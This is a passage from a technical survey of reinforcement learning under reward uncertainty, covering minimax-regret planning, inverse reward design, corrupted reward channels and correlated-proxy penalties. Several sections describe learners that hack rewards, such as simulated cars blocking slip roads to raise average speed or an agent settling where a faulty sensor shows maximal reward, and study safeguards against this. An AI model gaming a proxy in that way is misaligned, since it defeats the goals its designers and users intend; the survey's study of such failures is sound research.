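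The shortcut fails if an inequality links different rewards. Suppose that nausea subtracts one to three points, a hospital stay subtracts two to four, and the two together subtract at most five. For a policy that causes much nausea, the worst case is then three points for nausea and two for a stay. For a policy that causes many stays, it is one point for nausea and four for a stay. A planner that works backwards one state at a time cannot determine which case applies, because that depends on the whole policy. Regan and Boutilier (2010) point out in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* that linear programming can still find the maximin policy. A linear program optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, and standard software solves even large ones quickly.

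The minimax-regret policy solves

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\ \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\ \max_{g \in \mathcal{F}}\ \left( r \cdot g - r \cdot f \right).$$

We can picture the problem as a game in which the planner chooses $f$, and an adversary then chooses a reward function $r$ and a rival policy $g$ to make $f$ perform as badly as possible relative to $g$. Regret here means how far a single plan falls short of the best policy for the same reward function, not the cumulative regret of a learner.

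For example, policy A prescribes the usual drug and policy B prescribes a new one. Two candidate reward functions remain, and under each of them A or B is optimal.

| | Value under $r_1$ | Value under $r_2$ | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Maximin picks A, which gives up a possible gain of 0.6 to avoid a possible loss of 0.1. Minimax regret picks B. If the planner can randomise and chooses B with probability $p$, its regret is $0.1p$ under $r_1$ and $0.6(1-p)$ under $r_2$. The maximum regret is smallest when the two are equal, at $p = 6/7$, where it is about 0.086. Maximin still picks A when randomising is allowed, because any chance of B lowers the worst-case value below 0.4.

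With separate bounds, the adversary's best choice of reward against a given rival $g$ produces a regret of

$$\sum_{s,a} \Big( m(s,a)\,[g(s,a) - f(s,a)] + w(s,a)\,|g(s,a) - f(s,a)| \Big).$$

Maximin penalises a policy for visiting uncertain states. The absolute value in this formula means that regret also penalises a policy for avoiding uncertain states that a competing policy would visit. Where the two policies behave alike, the uncertainty cancels out.

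Minimax regret does not guarantee a minimum value, so a doctor who needs at least 0.4 for every patient should not use it. Its choice can also depend on options that nobody would pick. If the planner cannot mix policies and we add a policy C worth 1.0 under $r_1$ and 0 under $r_2$, the largest regrets become 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 1.0 for C. Adding C therefore switches the choice from B to A, even though C has the largest regret.

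Minimising worst-case regret can also mean accepting a small chance of a large harm. If B were worth $-100$ under $r_1$ instead of 0.3, a planner limited to a single policy would pick A. But a planner that could mix policies would still choose B with a probability of about 0.6%, because this lowers the maximum regret from 0.6 to 0.596. Maximin would never choose B. The case for minimax regret is therefore strongest when the possible losses are about as large as the possible gains.

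Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, object that worst-case planning may produce mediocre results under every possible reward, and that the resulting policy depends heavily on an uncertainty set that people often choose by rough convention. As a compromise, they maximise $\lambda$ times the value under a nominal reward, the designer's best guess, plus $1-\lambda$ times the worst-case value. If the nominal reward lies at the midpoint of separate bounds, this amounts to planning with $m - (1-\lambda)w$, which subtracts only part of the uncertainty. Buckman and colleagues scale their penalty for offline learning in the same way.

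Xu and Mannor's algorithm finds the best policies for all values of $\lambda$ in one pass, so the user can see the whole trade-off before choosing. In their example, an operator decides when to replace an ageing machine whose running costs are uncertain. The plan that trusts the nominal costs has an expected cost of 16.8 if those costs are right and 29.3 in the worst case. Planning for the worst case lowers the worst-case figure to 25.7 but raises the nominal one to 18.8. When Xu and Mannor drew 300 sets of costs at random, the nominal plan did well on average, and the more cautious plans did better only under a measure that heavily penalised large deviations.

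In *Percentile optimization for Markov decision processes with parameter uncertainty*, Delage and Mannor propose a family of criteria between optimism and pessimism, and find that some are easy to compute and others highly intractable. Minimax regret requires only the set of possible rewards, not the probability distribution over them that a percentile criterion requires.

### Finding the policy

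The definition of minimax regret contains one constraint for every reward function and rival policy, far too many to write down. Regan and Boutilier begin with a few of them and add others as required, a method called constraint generation. The master problem is a linear program:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F},\ \delta}\ \delta \quad \text{such that} \quad \delta \ge r_i \cdot g_i - r_i \cdot f \ \text{ for each pair } (g_i, r_i) \text{ found so far.}$$

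The master problem's solution is the best policy against the adversary's moves listed so far. A second program then searches for the adversary's best reply to that policy. If the reply causes more regret than $\delta$, the algorithm adds it to the list and solves the master problem again. Otherwise, the policy is optimal.

In the drug example, suppose the list contains only the pair $(\text{A}, r_1)$. The master problem returns policy A with $\delta = 0$. The adversary replies with $r_2$ and policy B, which gives A a regret of 0.6. With both pairs on the list, the master problem returns the mixture with 6/7 on B and $\delta \approx 0.086$. The adversary cannot find a higher regret than this, so the algorithm stops after two rounds.

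Finding the adversary's reply takes the most computation. The adversary chooses $r$ and $g$ together, and the product $r \cdot g$ is not linear in the pair. The 2009 method writes this search as a mixed-integer program, with binary variables that select the rival's action in each state. Such programs can take exponentially long to solve.

A cleverer formulation is unlikely to remove the difficulty entirely. Xu and Mannor (2009), in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes*, proved that computing the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard when the rewards are uncertain, so no algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time unless P = NP. For a fixed policy, the adversary's best reward function always lies at a corner of the polytope, but there can be too many corners to check. Twelve rewards with separate bounds give 4,096 corners, and 300 give about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Maximin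 avoids this problem because it doesn't compare the policy with a rival that changes with the reward.

The planner also cannot solve for minimax regret by working backwards through time, even if only one reward is uncertain. Suppose there is no discounting and a doctor either gives a standard treatment worth 0.5 or refers the patient to a clinic, which offers a known therapy worth 0.4 and a new one worth anything from 0 to 1. Considered alone, the clinic should use the new therapy with probability 0.6, which gives a maximum regret of 0.24. If the doctor takes this as fixed and then chooses the best probability of referral, the maximum regret of the whole plan is about 0.283. Optimising both decisions together means referring half the patients and giving them all the new therapy, which lowers the maximum regret to 0.25. The joint plan has no use for the known therapy because the standard treatment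 is always better, so the right choice at the clinic depends on an option that the doctor has already passed up.

In *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) tried to recover a step-by-step calculation by using a recursion for regret. They described the method as exact when the uncertainties in different states are independent, but later issued a corrigendum for an error in the paper, so that claim may not hold.

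### Policies that could be best for someone

Regan and Boutilier's 2010 paper speeds up the search for the adversary's reply. The adversary gains most from a rival policy that is optimal for its chosen reward function, so it only needs to consider policies that are optimal for at least one reward function in $\mathcal{R}$. These are called nondominated policies. Once the planner has a list of them, it can replace the mixed-integer program with one small linear program per policy. In their tests on tiny random problems with three to seven states and five actions, this took roughly a tenth of the time.

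Their algorithm for making the list, πWitness, takes a policy that is already on it, changes the action in one state and asks whether the altered policy beats everything on the list under some feasible reward. If so, the algorithm finds the optimal policy for that reward and adds it. When no such change helps, the list is complete. In problems whose reward depended on only two attributes of the state, the list grew from about 3 policies with 4 states to about 11 with 64 states. The number of uncertain rewards mattered far more. These are the averages for 20 random problems of each kind, all with 64 states:

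| Uncertain reward parameters | Nondominated policies | Time to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

Eight reward parameters are few for a medical problem, but a partial list of policies is often enough. If the best policy on the list is within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy overall for every feasible reward, then the planner's policy has a maximum regret within $2\varepsilon$ of the minimum. On problems with 256 states and six reward parameters, 500 policies brought the average relative error in minimax regret below 2%. The planner needed nearly two hours to find those policies, but it could do so before the user arrived. It then computed each minimax-regret solution in under 0.4 seconds.

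In *A Geometric Approach to Find Nondominated Policies to Imprecise Reward MDPs*, Silva and Costa (2011) gave a faster way to build the list of nondominated policies. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, such as nausea and recovery time, and plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are the expected amounts of each feature. If the weights are unrestricted, the nondominated policies are the corners of the smallest convex shape around these points, so a method from geometry can find them.

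Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, divide the set of rewards into regions that each have the same optimal policy, and step from one region to its neighbours. The running time grows only in proportion to the number of nondominated policies. On problems with 64 states, five actions and four reward parameters, an average of about 10,700 policies were nondominated, out of about $5 \times 10^{44}$ that choose a fixed action in each state. An approximate version of the algorithm came within 5% of the true minimax regret in 26 seconds, compared with 243 seconds for πWitness, although it kept about ten times as many policies. These problems had about a thousand times as many nondominated policies as Regan and Boutilier's with the same nominal number of parameters, so the number of parameters alone is a poor guide to difficulty.

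### Asking questions until the regret is small

The planner can also use minimax regret to decide when it has enough information about the reward. If its policy has a maximum regret of 0.02, no further information about the reward could reveal a policy that is better by more than 0.02. The worst-case value can't be used this way, because a guarantee of 0.4 is compatible with a best possible value of 0.4 or of 1.0.

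Regan and Boutilier's planner uses bound queries of the form "is $r(s,a)$ at least $b$?". For each reward, it multiplies the width of the range by how often the current policy receives that reward. It queries the reward with the largest product and sets $b$ at the middle of that reward's range. The answer adds a linear inequality that removes part of $\mathcal{R}$. The planner then recomputes the minimax-regret policy and repeats the process until the maximum regret is acceptable.

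In the drug example, suppose the value of B is a single uncertain reward between 0.3 and 1.0. The current mixture uses B most of the time, so the planner asks the user whether this reward is at least 0.65. If the user says yes, B is certainly better than A and the questions end, even though the reward could still be anything from 0.65 to 1.0. If the user says no, the maximum regret falls from 0.086 to about 0.071 and the planner asks again.

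A maximin planner with the same rule for choosing questions would not ask about B. It has chosen A, which never incurs the uncertain reward, so the product for that reward is zero. The pessimistic bandit learner gets stuck in much the same way. This helps explain why Regan and Boutilier found in their 2009 experiments that minimax regret was a much more effective guide to questioning than maximin. They also found that the planner could often prove its policy optimal with little information about the reward.

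The 2011 paper tests the approach on a model of COACH, a system that guides people with dementia through daily tasks such as washing their hands. At each step the system can do nothing, give a prompt at one of several levels of intrusiveness, or call a caregiver. The reward combines a large bonus for finishing the task, a small one for each step completed, and penalties for delays and prompts. The tested version had 14 steps, about 3,000 state-action pairs, and 12 unknown reward parameters, which the planner would have to learn from a caregiver.

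A full list of nondominated policies would have made the planner too slow to question a user interactively. Regan and Boutilier limited the list to fewer than 5% of them, so that each computation took at most a second. During the ten seconds they assumed a user took to answer, the planner deleted policies that previous answers had ruled out and added new ones. A new algorithm selected the additions by searching for the reward function at which the current list had the largest error. The algorithm also bounds that error, so the planner could add the bound to the computed regret and still give the user a valid guarantee.

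With this updating, the planner needed about 12 questions to reduce its bound on the maximum regret to 20% of the starting level, and about 60 to find the optimal policy. With a fixed list, it needed almost 35 questions to reach 20%, and it stalled at about 18% after 40. Sixty questions is about five per parameter, which seems feasible for a caregiver who answers them only once.

The evidence is limited to fairly small simulations. The random tests placed every range around a "true" reward, so the feasible set always contained it, and Regan and Boutilier set the ranges for COACH similarly. They report no trial with real caregivers, who might contradict themselves or struggle to say whether the penalty for a prompt should exceed 0.3 points. The method treats each answer as final, so one mistaken answer can permanently exclude the intended reward. They suggest that comparisons between whole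 courses of events might suit people better than questions about numbers. Regan and Boutilier (2011) also develop questions for rewards that are sums of separate parts, in *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*.

### From questions to learning by acting

The word "online" in the title of the COACH paper refers to updating the policy list during the questioning. The planner knows all the transition probabilities and learns from answers, not from the results of its actions. Regan and Boutilier acknowledge in a footnote to the 2009 paper that their problem involves no trade-off between exploring and exploiting. Their results therefore don't directly show how much reward an online learner would lose while it learns.

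Later work moved towards online learning in different ways. Weng and Zanuttini (2013), in *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, query a tutor during planning instead of between complete plans. Their algorithm starts with only the order of the rewards, and the tutor compares two sequences of rewards when planning depends on which is better. The algorithm still requires a known transition model.

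Several researchers extended minimax regret to uncertainty about the environment as well as the reward. *Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues, 2013) handles uncertain transitions and rewards by sampling the possible models. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) defines regret over a finite list of decision processes that may differ in their rewards, transitions and starting states. These methods plan for a fixed set of possible decision processes.

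In *Accommodating Picky Customers* (2020), by contrast, the learner has to discover the transition probabilities by acting. The reward is a weighted sum of several known objectives, and the weights can change in every episode, even in the least convenient way. The learner's cumulative regret grows at most in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{d, S\}\, H^2 S A K},$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of objectives, $S$ the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the length of an episode and $K$ the number of episodes. The benchmark is the best policy for each episode's own weights. Four times as many episodes only double this bound. However, the learner is told the weights at the start of each episode. It never has to choose a policy while they are uncertain or decide which question to ask about them.

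Regan and Boutilier's guarantee would carry over, in a weaker form, to a learner with an estimated model of the world. Suppose that, for every policy and every feasible reward function, the estimated value is within $\eta$ of the true one. Regret is a difference between two values, so the true maximum regret exceeds the computed one by at most $2\eta$. If the computed maximum regret is 0.05 and $\eta$ is 0.1, the learner can guarantee a true regret of at most 0.25. Further questions about the reward could lower this bound only to 0.2, so the learner then needs data about the world more than it needs answers.

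Gathering those data still requires exploration, which minimax regret does not plan for. It does make a learner less cautious. In the earlier example of an untried option worth between 0.2 and 0.9 and a safe one worth 0.5, the largest possible regret is 0.3 for the untried option and 0.4 for the safe one, so a learner that had to choose one of them would try the new option. But if the range began at 0.05, it would choose the safe option in every round, no matter how many rounds remained in which it could use the result of a single trial, because the rule compares gains and losses within one decision and assigns no value to information.

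When there are traps, asking questions has one advantage over running trials, because a user can say how bad a permanent injury would be without anyone suffering one. The learner can then settle that part of the reward before it acts. To learn facts about the world, such as whether a particular drug causes the injury, it still needs existing evidence, a mentor or a risky trial.

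## The case for treating the stated reward as evidence about the intended one

Regan and Boutilier's planner is designed for a reward known to be imprecise. Often, though, a designer specifies an exact reward function that is wrong, and the learner cannot detect the mistake from the rewards it collects. The learner can treat the stated reward as evidence about the intended one instead of maximising it as written. How much it can infer depends on what it can assume about the error.

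### Inferring what the designer meant

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that a designer picks a reward function that produces good behaviour in the training environment they have in mind. The reward function is then good evidence of what the designer wants in that environment, but poor evidence of how they value anything it did not contain.

They describe a course of action by its feature counts, such as the number of steps on grass and on dirt, and take the reward to be a weighted sum of these counts. Let $\phi_v$ be the average feature counts of a robot that follows the weights $v$ in the training environment. If the intended weights are $w$, the designer writes the proxy weights $\tilde w$ with probability

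$$P(\tilde w \mid w) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \phi_{\tilde w})}{\sum_v \exp(\beta\, w \cdot \phi_v)},$$

where the sum covers every set of weights the designer could have written and $\beta$ measures the designer's skill. If two proxies lead to behaviour worth 0.9 and 0.5 under the intended reward, a designer with $\beta = 5$ is about seven times as likely to write the better one. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives a posterior over the intended weights.

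The exact posterior is usually impractical to compute, because it requires solving a planning problem for every alternative proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either sample some of the alternatives or have the robot infer a reward as if the designer had demonstrated the proxy's training behaviour $\beta$ times.

The main example is a robot that has to reach a target. Its designer expects only grass and dirt, so the proxy reward gives lava a weight of zero. Since the training environment has no lava, every $\phi_v$ has a lava count of zero, and the lava weight cancels out of the formula. The zero is therefore no evidence about lava's intended weight, and if the weights are independent under the prior, the robot's belief about lava doesn't change.

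The robot is pessimistic only when it plans. It samples reward functions from the posterior and applies the maximin rule to them, because planning for the average of the posterior would ignore the disagreement between the candidate rewards. If the sampled lava weights range from −10 to 10, a path across one lava square could lose 10 points, so the robot takes any detour that loses less.

Maximin's choice here depends on the zero point of each reward function, which is arbitrary. Suppose two candidate reward functions remain, and a new drug scores 10 and 5 under them while the usual drug scores 4 and 6. The worst cases are 5 and 4, so maximin picks the new drug. If we instead measure both drugs from the usual one, the new drug scores 6 and −1, the usual drug scores 0 and 0, and maximin picks the usual drug. Minimax regret picks the new drug on either scale, because it compares policies under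 one reward function at a time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points and got the best results with the average behaviour from training, probably because their test maps resembled the training maps.

The experiments used small grid maps, with 70% dirt and 30% grass in training and 5% lava in testing. Robots that used the inference entered lava less often than robots that took the proxy literally. In a separate experiment on reward hacking, the robot had two terrain sensors that always agreed in training, so the proxy could not show which one the designer cared about. In testing, lava gave the same reading as the target on one sensor and the same reading as grass on the other. The cautious robot preferred a target on which both sensors agreed.

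The method also helped when the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw measurements per square. Both kinds of robot did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target. Inference became harder because the training behaviour then depended on the labels. The labels are not a weighted sum of the raw measurements, so it was harder to find weights that explained the behaviour. All of these designers were simulated, and the robots planned on maps instead of learning by trial and error.

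### When the model of the designer is wrong

The inference can only be as good as its model of the designer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lists what the method assumes is known: the proxy, the options from which the designer chose it, and how the robot turns a reward into behaviour. In practice, someone has to guess both the options and $\beta$.

A wrong assumption about how the designer chooses rewards can make the robot confident in the wrong reward. Suppose the designer had two reward functions to choose from and, through a systematic mistake, wrote the one whose training behaviour is worth 0.3 under the intended reward instead of the one whose behaviour is worth 0.8, and that a rival reward function values the two behaviours the other way round. With $\beta = 10$ and equal priors, the intended reward has a posterior probability of 0.7%. A robot that samples 50 reward functions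 from this posterior misses the intended one about 71% of the time. When it does, its worst-case plan offers no protection.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that their error model is simple and propose to study designers with systematic biases. They also concede that the method needs a prior that includes the intended reward or something close to it. In their defence, a literal reading of the proxy assumes even more, since it requires that the designer made no mistake in any environment. Lowering $\beta$ also helps. With $\beta = 2$, the intended reward in the example keeps a probability of 27%, but the agent becomes more cautious about everything the designer got right. This defence works well for omissions like lava, where the method doesn't need a precise estimate of the designer's skill, but less well for mistakes that already affected behaviour in training.

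The posterior depends only on the proxy and the training environment, so the robot's own experience cannot correct it. Driving over lava may teach the robot what lava does to its wheels, but not how much the designer minds. To learn that, the robot needs another statement from the designer, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to be essential. Questions would also reduce needless caution, since a worst-case planner avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava.

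### Rewards that are false in some states

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models the distortion of the reward without modelling the designer. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, but the learner observes $\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$, where the unknown function $C_s$ may distort the reward in that state. The distortion could come from a badly chosen reward, a broken sensor or deliberate tampering. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward.

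Without further assumptions, no learner can do well in every possible world. Every world has a mirror world in which each true reward $\dot R(s)$ becomes $1 - \dot R(s)$, and the distortion changes so that the learner observes exactly the same rewards. The robot therefore has no more reason to distrust the reward it observes in the shower than the reward for baking cakes. Because the learner acts identically in both worlds, its true rewards in the two add up to 1 per step. Everitt and colleagues deduce that the worst-case regret of every policy, measured against the best policy for the true reward, is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

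Everitt and colleagues assume that at most $q$ states are corrupt and that the designers may have secured certain other states, such as those inside the laboratory. To make the task easier still, they rule out traps, let the learner stay in any state, and assume that high rewards are common. They reject the assumption that the observed reward is always within some margin of the true one, because a corrupt state can show a reward of 1 when the true reward is 0. That assumption would have given a set of bounded rewards like Regan and Boutilier's.

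Treating the reward as evidence can still fail. Everitt and colleagues consider a Bayesian learner that maximises expected true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence. After visiting every state, it settles in the one with the highest expected true reward. But another world it considers possible can produce the same observations with only two corrupt states, yet give that state the lowest true reward and some other state a reward of 1. With 100 states that might be corrupt, the learner's worst-case regret approaches 0.99 per step, out of a possible 1. The learner still does as well as it can on average over its own beliefs. But Everitt and colleagues point out that in their examples the corrupt states are exactly the ones a learner prefers, so the worst case is a realistic concern.

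More trials do not help, because the learner can observe a state's reward only while it is in that state, and every visit to the shower gives the same false reading.

### Cross-checks and limited optimisation

The learner can avoid this problem if it receives information about one state while it is in another. For example, it could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is worthwhile. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback and prove that the learner can identify the true reward function if it can observe each state's reward either from a secured state or from more than $2q$ different states. At most $q$ of those reports are false, so a majority vote is correct. If up to three states may be corrupt, observations from seven states are enough.

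Under these conditions, more online data removes the uncertainty, and the average regret per step falls to zero. The guarantee on how long this takes is very weak, because the proof relies on random exploration. For 10 states, 4 actions and a longest expected journey of 5 steps, the guarantee allows about 21 billion steps on average. The theorem also requires that there are no traps, since the learner has to visit the corrupt states too.

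Everitt and colleagues think that stories and careful human evaluations could meet the conditions, because people can describe almost any state from almost anywhere. Watching a person act is less reliable, since an action mostly reveals the value of nearby states. In one of their examples, all of the learner's evidence about a person's preferences comes from a corrupt state, where it misperceives the person's action. The learner concludes that the person wants to be in that state, so it stays there permanently.

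If no cross-check is available, "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" recommends limited optimisation through Jessica Taylor's idea of quantilisation. The learner explores all the states, lists those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, picks one at random and stays there. We can see this as a form of pessimism. A maximin learner that has to settle in one state cannot rank the states whose rewards might be corrupt. If it picks at random from $n$ such states, an adversary who corrupts $q$ of them spoils its choice with probability at most $q/n$.

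With the best choice of $\delta$, the regret per step among $N$ states is at most

$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/N}\right)^2.$$

This bound is about 0.06 if 0.1% of the states are corrupt and 0.36 if 4% are. The formula assumes that many states have high rewards. Everitt and colleagues also give a version for learners that cannot stay in one state, but its bound is often weak and they describe the algorithm as impractical.

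In simulations on a grid of 25 tiles, one corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was truly worth 0, and one, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9. After a million steps with four goal tiles, a standard learning algorithm was earning a true reward of about 0.01 per step, while the quantilising learner with $\delta = 0.8$ averaged 0.77 over 100 runs. With one goal tile, the quantilising learner averaged only 0.05, below the 0.45 that an even choice between the two eligible tiles, the goal and the corrupt one, would give. Lowering $\delta$ to 0.2 raised its average to 0.38. The results varied widely between runs because each run's result depends on a single random choice.

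### Proxies that fail away from familiar behaviour

Counting corrupt states is awkward in large problems. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start instead from the idea that a designer finds a proxy plausible because it tracks the true goal in ordinary behaviour. In their traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars try to improve the flow among human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as everyone drives normally. But a learner that maximises average speed makes its cars block the slip roads, so motorway traffic moves freely while the cars behind them wait indefinitely.

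Let $\pi_0$ be a base policy, such as typical human driving, and let $\mu_0(s,a)$ be its visitation frequencies, rescaled as shares that sum to 1. A proxy $\tilde R$ is $r$-correlated with the true reward $R$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_0}\!\left[\frac{\tilde R - \tilde m}{\tilde\sigma}\cdot\frac{R - m}{\sigma}\right] = r > 0,$$

where $\tilde m$, $m$, $\tilde\sigma$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The definition allows the two rewards to differ by any amount in states that the base policy never visits.

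For a new policy $\pi$ with visit shares $\mu_\pi$, let $\Delta$ and $\tilde\Delta$ be its gains over the base policy in true and proxy reward, each in standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\Delta \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde\Delta - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{(\mu_\pi - \mu_0)^2}{\mu_0},$$

provided that $\pi$ never does anything that the base policy never does. The learner maximises the bracket, which is the proxy gain minus a penalty for changing how often it visits each state and takes each action there. This is where pessimism enters, because the penalty allows for the worst that the unexplained part of the proxy could do.

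For example, let $r = 0.8$, and suppose the base policy spends 1% of its time on slip roads. A policy that raises this to 10%, and keeps the rest of its time in the same proportions, has a penalty of about 0.54. It is guaranteed to improve the true reward only if the proxy rises by more than 0.54 standard deviations. If the base policy spends only 0.1% of its time on slip roads, raising this to 10% gives a penalty of about 1.88.

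Developers of language models usually penalise changes in the choice of action instead. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, no penalty of this kind can guarantee an improvement. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy gives only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, but the patient's glucose drifts far out of the healthy range, which a penalty on visited states detects.

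Computing the penalty exactly is impractical in large problems, so a neural network estimates it by learning to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. The table gives the true reward (higher is better) in four of the paper's environments. The proxy rewards in these environments leave out, respectively, delays on slip roads, the political damage from lockdowns, patients' health, and whether tomatoes are really watered.

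| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty on visits prevented reward hacking in all four. In the glucose environment, it closed about 86% of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward, but in the pandemic environment only about 11%. Each figure is the median of five runs at the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which nobody could choose in a real project where the true reward is unknown. (In a fifth environment, a language model, the two penalties coincide because each response counts as a single action.)

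Safety does not imply progress, either. Laidlaw and colleagues construct problems in which some policy improves both the stated and the intended reward, but the lower bound is never above zero. A learner that leaves the base policy only when the bound is positive will therefore never leave it.

### The worst case over all correlated rewards

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, apply the maximin rule directly. Their uncertainty set contains every reward function that has correlation $r$ with the proxy under the base policy. They calculate the worst of these for any given policy and obtain the guarantee

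$$\Delta \ge r\tilde\Delta - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \tilde\Delta^2}.$$

With $r = 0.8$, $\chi^2 = 1$ and a proxy gain of 0.9, the new bound guarantees a true gain of 0.46, compared with 0.38 under the earlier bound. The new bound ranks policies more accurately, but it is positive for exactly the same policies as the earlier one, so it does not certify any additional policy as an improvement.

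In tests on the same five kinds of environment, the new method had better worst-case returns than the 2024 method and comparable true rewards. The better worst-case returns are unsurprising, since the new method optimises the worst case. Liu and colleagues had to exclude runs that reached states the base policy never visits, because the worst case has no limit there. A variant that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features did best when it had the right features, but did worse when the test rewards depended on other features.

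Their most practical finding is that the network that estimates the change in visits needs more training than the 2024 method gave it. Some of that method's policies strayed into states that the base policy never visits, and longer training greatly reduced this. More online data helps because the part of the estimation error that comes from limited data shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/4}$ with $n$ samples, so 16 times the data halves that part.

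However, no amount of such data reveals $r$, because the learner observes only the proxy. The penalty therefore doesn't shrink with every trial, unlike the margins that bandit learners use. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose $r$. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. Designers could estimate $r$ by asking people to score a sample of the base policy's behaviour, but that sample would not cover the states that only a new policy would reach.

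## The case for exploring optimistically and guarding against error pessimistically

Some researchers argue that a learner should not take the same attitude to everything it does not know. It can be optimistic about questions that trials can settle, such as how a drug usually affects patients. But it should plan for the worst about conditions in other hospitals, which trials in one hospital cannot reveal, and about harms too serious to learn about by causing them.

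Theorists more often use optimism for online learning and pessimism for offline learning. In *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) have the learner find the model that makes its data most probable and keep every other model that fits nearly as well. Online, the learner plans with the most favourable of these models, and offline with the least favourable. Its online regret over $K$ episodes then grows no faster than about $\sqrt{K}$, and no faster than a power of $\log K$ if the world is deterministic. The proof assumes realizability, meaning that one of the candidate models is correct. Without that assumption, the learner needs some way to find and repair its model's errors.

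### Why a nearly correct model can be useless

*PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model* (Jiang, 2018) studies how many real trials a learner saves by starting with a simulator. In one example, a robot has to reach a star behind a wall with a single gate. The robot does not know where the gate is, and an episode ends whenever it runs into the wall. The simulator is correct except that it shows the gate as closed. This error affects only one state-action pair, but it makes the simulator useless, because the robot still has to test the wall section by section. With 1,000 sections, that takes about 500 attempts on average, as many as without a simulator.

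Jiang requires the simulator to stay optimistic throughout the repair. Whichever errors the learner has corrected so far, the best policy in the partly repaired simulator must still earn at least as much reward there as the best policy earns in reality. Requiring this only of the original simulator would not be enough. A simulator that shows an open gate in the wrong place would meet that requirement, but the robot would head for the false gate, hit the wall and correct the error, leaving it with a simulator that has no gate.

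Under this condition, a simple loop works. The learner runs the simulator's best policy in the real world and stops if the reward is about as high as the simulator predicted. If the reward falls short, the policy must be reaching states where the simulator is wrong. The learner keeps running it until it has enough observations of some state and action, replaces the simulator's prediction there with the observed frequencies, and plans again. As with bandits, the learner corrects errors that overstate the reward but not those that understate it.

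Suppose the simulator is wrong about $n$ state-action pairs, an episode lasts $H$ steps, and the learner accepts a loss of $\varepsilon$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the loop needs about $n^2H^4/\varepsilon^3$ real episodes, however many states there are. This is encouraging for very large problems with few errors, but even $n = 10$, $H = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would require about a billion episodes. If the simulator does not stay optimistic, the learner is only guaranteed a reward close to the lowest that any partly repaired simulator predicts.

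Many simulators are too complicated to edit. Jiang's second algorithm leaves the simulator as it is and ends a simulated episode as soon as it reaches a pair where the learner has found the simulator to be wrong. The planner then assigns no further reward to that pair. This pessimistic patch needs only about $n^2H^2/\varepsilon^3$ episodes, or 10 million in the example, but it can discard something valuable. Suppose the simulator wrongly predicts that the gate will teleport the robot straight to the star. The first algorithm learns where the gate really leads, while the second blocks the gate, which makes its guarantee worthless.

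Jiang also proves that a learner cannot achieve such savings if it collects all its real data before it consults the simulator. The learner has to alternate between planning and acting, because the plans show which errors matter. He acknowledges that it may be unrealistic to expect a simulator of a very large world to be wrong in only a few places. In his analysis, the robot can start again after every collision, so the result does not cover traps.

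A learner cannot fully repair its model if its class of models does not contain the true one. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) gives an example from a simple video game called Shooter. A ship loses 1 point for each bullet it fires and earns 20 points for hitting the centre of a target. The model predicts each pixel from a patch of neighbouring pixels that is too small to show everything that matters, so when a bullet is about to hit a target, the model predicts a garbled picture that never appears in the real game.

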